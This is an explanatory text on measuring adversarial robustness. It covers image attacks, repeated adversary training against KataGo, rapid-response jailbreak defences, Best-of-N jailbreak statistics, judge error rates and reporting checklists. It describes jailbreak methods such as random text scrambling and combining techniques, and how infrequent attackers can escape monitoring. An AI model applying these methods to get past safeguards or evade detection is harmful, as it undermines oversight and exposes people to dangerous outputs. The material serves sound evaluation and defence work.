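In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) tried to work out in general when training against one attack protects against another. Their "source", $S(x)$, is the set of altered images that the defender trains on, and their "target", $T(x)$, is the set that the attacker can actually use. They define an attacker as unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

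An attack on image backgrounds fits this definition. *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) allowed small changes to the main object and much larger ones to the background, where viewers pay less attention. In one illustration, the limits were 4/255 for the object and 20/255 for the background. Training a classifier on changes of up to 4/255 everywhere covers only part of this attack, which defeated classifiers that were robust to conventional attacks. Training on the new attack made classifiers more robust to it and left their robustness to conventional attacks about the same.

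The question is how much the model's expected worst-case loss, $L$, can rise when the attacker moves from $S$ to $T$. Dai and colleagues split the model into a part $h$ that turns an image into a list of features and a part $g$ that classifies those features. The argument has three steps:

1. Everything in $S(x)$ is also in $T(x)$, so the increase in the worst loss for an image can't exceed the largest difference in loss between any two images in $T(x)$.
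2. If two images have features a distance $d$ apart, $g$'s outputs differ by at most $\sigma d$ and the losses by at most $\rho \sigma d$. The constants $\sigma$ and $\rho$ describe how sharply the classifier and the loss can respond.
3. Averaging over all images gives

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T), \qquad V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

$V$ is the variation, or how far an attacker can move the features on average. For example, if $\rho = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $V = 0.1$, the new attack can raise the expected loss by at most 0.2. Robustness therefore carries over to a new attack when that attack can't move the model's features far.

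The defender can't measure the variation for an attack nobody has seen. The theory therefore assumes that small variation on the source guarantees fairly small variation on the target, but this isn't true of every model. Suppose all pixel values are multiples of 0.1 and the model rounds its input to the nearest tenth. Changes of up to 0.02 then don't move the features, but a change of 0.1 does. The source variation is zero, and it can't be used to predict the target variation.

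The practical suggestion is to penalise variation on the source during training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, adding the penalty to a method that trains on images altered within a limit on how different they look from the originals. The penalty seems to help somewhat, raising the average score on the benchmark's attacks from 26.2% to 29.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell considerably, from 75.0% to 69.4%.

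### Average and worst-case robustness

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) turned this research into a public leaderboard. It tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include pixel changes, warping, recolouring and changes to the compressed image. The leaderboard also records whether each defender trained with all of the attacks in the test (full knowledge), some of them (partial knowledge) or none of them (no knowledge).

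Their competitiveness ratio compares a model's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy that any model achieves under that attack. The following results for two defences are invented:

| Attack | Best known accuracy | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Warping | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Recolouring | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Average ratio | – | 67 | 60 |
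| Worst ratio | – | 10 | 60 |

Defence A has the better average, but an attacker who can choose will keep using whichever attack works, which here means recolouring the image and succeeding 95% of the time. The average is the right measure only if attacks arrive in the same proportions whatever the defence, as random faults do.

Dai and colleagues found that existing defences had made progress on average, but that under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10. This result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks in the test are. It may also understate the danger, because it is based on the single attack that does the most damage over the whole test set. If warping and recolouring each fool the model on a completely different 40% of images, an attacker who picks the better attack for each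 image succeeds on 80%.

The benchmark also measures how suddenly robustness disappears as the attack gets stronger. A model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.50 should do almost as well against attacks with a budget of 0.51. If its accuracy drops sharply between the two, the model has been fitted to the exact budget used in training, which real attackers don't have to stay within.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. This result needs confirmation because it comes from one independent researcher's test of his own software, but it is consistent with the larger benchmark.

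### Reactive and proactive defence

Defenders can work reactively, by waiting for an attack, studying it and updating the system, or proactively, by imagining an attacker, building the attack and fixing the weakness before anyone exploits it. Reactive defence deals only with attacks that occur, but the first ones do harm before the system is updated. Kang and colleagues mention advertisers who altered the pixels in their adverts to beat blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. Proactive defence can prevent the first loss, although the defender may prepare for attacks that never come and overlook a real one.

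Testing on held-out families shows how a system might fare before its first update. The tester also needs to know how well the updates work and whether they damage earlier protection.

In 2025, Sihui Dai and colleagues studied this as continual robust training, in which developers fine-tune a model on each new attack as it appears. Simple fine-tuning makes the model less robust to earlier attacks. To counter this, they penalise how far an attack moves the model's final scores, during both initial training and later fine-tuning. In tests on three image datasets with over 100 combinations of attacks, this improved robustness with little extra training time. Talluri points out that all the attacks came from a closed list, so the experiments don't show what happens when an attacker invents one that isn't on it.

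### Repeated rounds against KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has been through several rounds of attack and defence. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries, which are Go programs that play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn whatever makes that copy lose.

An early adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo may pass, then trained another adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings,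 although the adversary generally plays Go poorly. Strong human players learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang and Gleave, tested that defence and two of their own. One of theirs alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

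| Program under attack | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo before these defences | More than 97% |
| Trained on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The percentages don't reliably rank the defences, because win rates also depend on how far ahead each program is allowed to search. But in every case, the new adversary won most of its games. Some of the defences stopped the adversaries researchers already knew about, so a tester who had replayed only those adversaries would have reported that the problem was solved.

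Most of the successful new attacks were still cyclic, but they formed and captured the ring in different ways. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the trick rather than to judge correctly whether a ring is safe. This failure is harder to excuse than losing to a wholly new idea. Go should also be easier to defend than a chatbot, because it has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and unlimited practice games. Nine rounds were not enough, but this doesn't show that no defence can work, since a tenth round or a different method might have done better.

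### Rapid response

A defender who can't block every attack in advance can try to respond faster to new ones. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this approach, which they called *rapid response*, on jailbreaks. The defender sees a few successful examples of a new jailbreak strategy, asks a language model to write many similar ones, and uses those to update a safeguard. The best method in the study fine-tuned a classifier that checks inputs before they reach the chatbot.

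After the defender had seen only one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants that differed from the examples. An attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work less than 0.25% of the time in the first case and less than 4% in the second. Again, testing on familiar attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is against variants, which attackers will try once they discover that the old version no longer works. Neither figure covers completely new strategies, for which the defender has to wait for an example.

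These figures also begin after the defender has noticed the attack and updated the system. The damage before that point depends on the delay. Suppose attackers make $v$ attempts a day, and each succeeds with probability $p_0$ before the update and $p_1$ afterwards. If the update arrives after $D$ days, the expected number of successes in the first $M$ days is

$$v\,\big[D\,p_0 + (M - D)\,p_1\big]$$

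The following figures assume 500 attempts a day over 30 days, with success falling from 60% to 4%.

| Update arrives after | Successes before the update | Successes afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 300 | 580 | 880 |
| 10 days | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
| Never | 9,000 | – | 9,000 |

With a ten-day delay, 3,000 attacks would still succeed even if the update were perfect. Halving the delay would then prevent far more successful attacks than improving the classifier.

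Defenders notice an attack sooner when it is attempted more often. If monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting each attempt, the first detection takes 100 attempts on average, which is about five hours at 500 attempts a day and 20 days at five a day. Either way, about 60 attempts will have succeeded by then. Rapid response suits attacks that many people copy, such as a jailbreak posted on a forum, because most of the attempts come after the first detection.

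It offers much less protection against a careful attacker who needs only a few successes. Someone who stops after five attempts has a 95% chance of escaping notice (0.99⁵), and an attack that works 60% of the time will succeed in three of those five attempts on average. A company worried about spam can accept this more easily than one worried about a single leak of customer records.

A realistic test of rapid response should therefore include the monitoring. The tester sends the new attack at a stated rate, mixed with ordinary traffic, without telling the defenders when it starts. The tester records when the defenders notice, when the update goes live and how many attacks succeed in the meantime. The test should also count the harmless requests that the updated safeguard blocks, since a rushed update can easily block too many of them.

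### A schedule for retesting

A test result describes how one version of a system performed against the attackers of one period. An organisation should test again when either changes, and choose which tests to run based on what changed.

| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The frozen set, then a fresh adaptive search |
| New or changed defence | The same, with the search designed for the finished defence |
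| Newly published attack | The published attack, then variants adapted to the system |
| Successful attack in use | Variants of that attack, and a search for others in its family |
| No trigger for three months | A fresh search with the best attack tools now available |

Three months is only a reasonable starting point. A system that can send money needs more frequent tests than one that sorts holiday photographs. The last row is necessary because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. For example, the newer attack agents in the previous section broke targets that had resisted older agents.

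The frozen set is a collection of past attacks that the tester keeps unchanged between rounds, apart from adding new successful ones. It is used for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. Continual training creates this risk because a model can lose its defences against earlier attacks while it learns to resist new ones. For a game-playing system, the set would consist of the old adversary programs. Developers should train on other examples of the same attacks rather than on the set itself, since a model can memorise the set without learning a general defence.

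A good score on the frozen set is not evidence of progress against new attacks. Attacks can also become fitted to a particular target, which Croce and colleagues suspect has already happened with a few public models on which researchers try out every new image attack. The fresh search avoids this by starting from the current system. It should follow the original threat model, including the order of moves, so that the attacker sees the new defence before choosing an attack.

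The tester should also log how much work the next successful attack takes. The following log for an email assistant is invented:

| Month | Trigger | Frozen attacks that work | Fresh search: time and cost to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Launch | 12 of 400 | 2 hours, $60 |
| March | New injection filter | 0 of 401 | 5 hours, $150 |
| May | New model | 9 of 402 | 1 hour, $30 |
| August | Retrained filter | 0 of 403 | None in 40 hours, $1,200 |

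The March filter stopped every old attack but raised the cost of a new one by only $90. In May, the new model reopened nine old weaknesses, which a fresh search alone might have missed. The August entry should stay as "none in 40 hours", because an unsuccessful search gives only a lower limit on the time an attacker would need.

A change in the logged results can come from the system or from the attacker. If the May search used a better attack agent than the March one, the agent alone may explain the fall from five hours to one. To check, the tester can keep the previous version of the system and run the new agent on it as well. If the new agent also breaks the March version in an hour, the attacker has improved. If it still needs five hours, the new model is weaker, and the organisation can go back to the old model while it looks for the cause.

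## Computing and reporting the result

After a round of attacks, a tester has a table with a row for every input and a column for every attack. Turning this table into a claim about the defence takes several calculations, and a mistake in any of them can make a weak defence look strong.

### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 40. The average is 35%, but an attacker who can use both will fool it on at least 40 images, because the second attack does that alone. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, the total is 70. The total depends on the overlap, so the tester should follow AutoAttack's rule and count an image as broken if any attack broke it.

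Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. Researchers often report only the success rate of their best attack, here 40%, which can greatly understate how many inputs an attacker could break. If 100 attacks each broke a different one of 100 images, the best attack's success rate would be 1%, although an attacker using all of them could break every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that counting per input settles comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, as long as both defences face the same threat model.

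The combined figure assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works before committing to one. This is true of an attacker who can test attacks privately on a copy of the model, but not of one who has a single attempt. The number of attempts also matters when a defence is randomised. Suppose a defence errs at random on 5% of submissions, and the tester submits 20 versions of each image. At least one version will succeed for 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the images. That figure is right for an attacker who can make 20 live attempts, but an attacker who picks a version that succeeded in testing and submits it once will succeed only 5% of the time. To measure the second attacker's success rate, the tester should choose a version by its average over several submissions and then test it on new submissions.

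### Success over several tries

An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The same formula applies to randomised image defences.

A tester can't put the average success rate from a test into this formula, because attacks succeed more often on some inputs than on others. The three invented systems below would all score 1% in a test that tried each of 100 harmful requests once.

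| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% for ten requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one request, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The tester therefore has to try each request many times and calculate its curve separately. If $c$ of $M$ recorded tries succeeded, the chance that $k$ of them, drawn at random, include a success is

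$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

With $c = 2$ successes in $M = 100$ tries, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 19%. The first success comes on average at try $(M+1)/(c+1)$, or about the 34th. Plotting the chance of success against the number of tries gives a curve for each request, and averaging these curves over all requests gives the success rate for the whole test.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation, warns that the calculation describes a real attacker only if the tries differ. If a system always gives the same answer to the same text, submitting that text 100 times amounts to one try. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries, a ratio that was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

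Tries can depend on one another in other ways. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later tries, while an account block after ten failures prevents any more. The way the tester collects data can also distort the estimate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that a well-known experiment on repeated jailbreaks stopped at the first success and drew its samples in batches of 60. Suppose an attack works half the time and the tester stops at the first success. A success on the first try then counts as one out of one, and the recorded success rate averages 69% instead of 50%. Running a fixed number of tries avoids this.

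### What Best-of-N studies found

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reported that experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and added typing errors in 159 harmful requests, resubmitting each request until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. With the altered versions, the success rate was 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. These results are for a 2024 model, but they show that testing each request once can greatly underestimate how often repeated attempts succeed.

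They also show that requests differ in difficulty. If every request had been equally hard, 41% within 100 tries would have meant practically 100% within 10,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by assuming that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Once the tester has measured the success rate at $n$ tries, the estimate for a larger number $N$ is

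$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each request. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit $\alpha \approx 0.21$. With that value, each tenfold increase in tries breaks about 39% of the requests not yet broken. If the pattern continued, the success rate at 100,000 tries would be about 87%.

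Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict results for 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple text alterations did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can extend beyond the data. Hughes and colleagues found that attack success followed a power law, $-\log \mathrm{ASR} = aN^{-b}$, and used it to predict the text results at 10,000 tries from 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent switch to faster growth at large $N$ may come from using small sets of requests. In a finite set, once only the hardest breakable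 request is left, the remaining failures fall exponentially with $N$. Forecasts for ten times as many tries as were tested have some support, but forecasts for a thousand times as many are mostly guesswork.

A single success may also be hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore considers a stricter measure that counts a request as broken only if all $k$ tries succeed. At 20% per try, the chance of at least one success in five is 67%, but the chance of five out of five is 0.03%. The first figure matters if an attacker needs only one dangerous answer, and the second matters if a criminal is selling a jailbreak that customers expect to work every time.

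Comparing success rates measured with different numbers of tries is a common mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for GCG. The new method's figure was based on the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG's was based on only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

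Plain repetition is therefore the baseline that a jailbreak should beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that made its answers very random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. Most of the 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model with about 50 tries, though the two studies used different judges. Hughes and colleagues did include this baseline, and after 500 tries their altered texts had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as plain repetition on three models.

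### When no attack succeeds

A clean record doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attacks would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. The 95% upper limit after $n$ failures is the rate that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 failures the limit is about 1%, and for 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The method assumes that trials are independent. If the tester repeated ten requests 30 times each and the repeats nearly always gave the same result, the test amounts to only ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

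When some attacks succeed, the tester can give a range for the success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on several models. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 combinations (6.3%) were universal, with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, of 5.0% to 8.0%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, none was universal, so the upper limit is 0.3%.

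That limit applies only to combinations drawn at random from the same pool. If an attacker invents a new technique or adapts to the model's answers, the rate could be anything. Testing a million more random combinations would lower the limit, but it still wouldn't apply to such attacks.

Kaur suggests comparing how an attack would fare against a weak system and a strong one. Suppose a skilled campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10%. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the system is weak by nine, so a tester who started at a 50% chance of weakness would end at 10%. By contrast, 520 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts would lower that chance only from 50% to about 44% if the weak system failed on 0.1% of prompts and the strong one on 0.05%. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate the real ones by running the campaign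 on systems whose weaknesses are known.

### How many alerts are real

A detector's false alarms depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of 10,089 alerts are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alerts that are real is

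$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a test set in which half the inputs are attacks, 98.9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. In real traffic, catching every attack would barely help, raising the share of correct alerts to only 1.0%. For half the alerts in real traffic to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.009%.

Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. An extra password check for 10,000 people may be reasonable if it stops 90 thefts, but closing their accounts would not be. A report should give both rates and the assumed frequency of attacks, so that the system's owner can redo the calculation with its own traffic.

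### Curves instead of single points

Results at a single perturbation budget can mislead. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 image classifiers with 15 attacks and found that the ranking of the defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps. They recommend plotting one curve of accuracy against the budget and another of accuracy against the number of steps or queries.

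To draw the first curve, the tester records the smallest successful change for each image, as AttackBench does, and counts the image as correct at every budget below that change. The following invented results show these changes for two defences on five images, measured in steps of 1/255.

| Defence | Smallest successful changes | Accuracy at 4 | At 8 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
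| B | 5, 6, 7, 9, 20 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

Defence B is better at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255, and defence A is better at 8/255. If a paper reported only the usual budget of 8/255, A would look like the better defence.

The second curve shows how many steps an attack needs. Dong and colleagues consider a defence that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after ten, even though accuracy ends at zero for both. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the tester stopped too soon.

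Measuring the curve in dollars instead of queries makes it easier to compare with an attacker's likely gain, but the dollar figure depends on the attacker's method. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 costs $102 if the attacker first screens each combination on eight requests, and $719 if every combination gets the full test. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Where no combination worked, the estimate is "more than $14,200". That figure is the same for every model and both methods, so it is at best a rough minimum for random search. An attacker with a better method might pay less.

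### Checking the judge

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester knows which attacks succeeded. For a photo classifier this only takes a comparison of labels, but for a chatbot another language model usually decides. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $T$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $F$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate $R$ is then, on average,

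$$R = T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has $T$ = 76% and $F$ = 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the difference in $T$ and $F$.

A tester who has measured $T$ and $F$ against human labels can estimate the true rate as $(R-F)/(T-F)$. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against people on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, a measured 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 37%. People then rechecked the 84 answers on which they and the judge had disagreed, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Agreement could not have fallen, because they did not recheck the answers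 on which they and the judge had agreed.

The overall figure understates how much the missed jailbreaks matter. In biology the judge missed a third of them, so a combination that worked on every biology request would be expected to score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may be part of the reason Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can't be the whole reason, because ten combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The researchers argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. But the 200 answers they checked from older Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

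Other audits found larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Putting one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts in 39 to 88% of cases, so a model that apologises and then complies could be rated safe.

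False positives accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack with 100 tries per request will seem to succeed on 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues had guarded against this by reading every flagged answer themselves.

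*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do little better than chance under attack. However, people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases and doesn't give a judge's accuracy on a whole test. The paper's advice to collect several flagged answers per request is still sound. If 30% of flagged answers are really harmful, one flagged answer gives 30% confidence that the attack worked, and five independent ones give 83%.

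The human labels also need a definition of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success, whereas Timm and colleagues require specific, usable guidance. The same answers can produce different success rates under these two rules even if the judge makes no errors.

### Proof and experiment

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer to a particular input. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 per pixel can lower the cat image's score of 0.2 by at most 0.15, so the answer stays "cat" whatever method the attacker uses.

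For neural networks, the calculation usually overestimates what an attacker can do, so some inputs have neither a proof nor a successful attack. Suppose a tester certifies 420 out of 1,000 images and breaks 380. The status of the other 200 is unknown, so the true robust accuracy is between 42%, the figure from the certificate alone, and 62%, the figure from the attack alone.

Training a network to be certifiable can reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. In the study by Dong and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained to be certifiable at a budget of 2/255 classified 66.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary network. The proof also covers only the permitted changes. It applies to any future attack that stays within them, but shifting the image sideways by one pixel falls outside them.

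### A reporting checklist

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures, comparing only quantities of the same kind, checking that the harmful requests really are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. The table lists these along with the other items from this section, and shows the details for FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

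| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Both models through their developers' interfaces, July 2026 |
| Attacker's goal | A specific, usable answer to a harmful request |
| Inputs | 360 requests in five domains; specialists reviewed half of them |
| Unit of success | A request for the casual attacker; a combination of techniques for the informed one |
| Tries | Ten per plain request; each combination on 8 requests per domain, then 24, then 72 if it kept passing |
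| How results combine | One success in ten breaks a request; one domain is enough to make a combination universal |
| Judge | GPT-5.4-mini; 2.3% false positives and 23.6% misses on 600 answers, partly from older models |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, or an upper limit where nothing succeeded |
| Cost | $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5, except biology; only a minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| False alarms | Not measured, because all 360 requests were harmful |
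| Certificate | None |

The results belong in a separate table with a row for each attacker. The percentages and intervals for the casual attacker are calculated from the published counts.

| Attacker | Test | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Repeats the plain request ten times | 15 of 360 requests answered: 4.2% (2.5–6.8%) | 1 of 360: 0.3% (0.0–1.6%) |
| Informed, searching at random | 1,000 combinations of known techniques | 63 universal: 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | None; upper limit 0.3% |
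| Informed, with experience | 500 combinations chosen by an expert | 385 universal: 77% | None |
| Well-funded | Adapts the attack to the model's answers | Not tested | Not tested |

The experienced attacker's row has no interval because one person chose the combinations, so they aren't a random sample. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because the first row counts requests and the next two count combinations.

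The last row has to stay in the table even though it is empty. Timm and colleagues deliberately left adaptive attacks for a later version of their test. On this evidence, OpenAI could say that none of 1,500 combinations of known techniques was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but not that the model resists a well-funded attacker.
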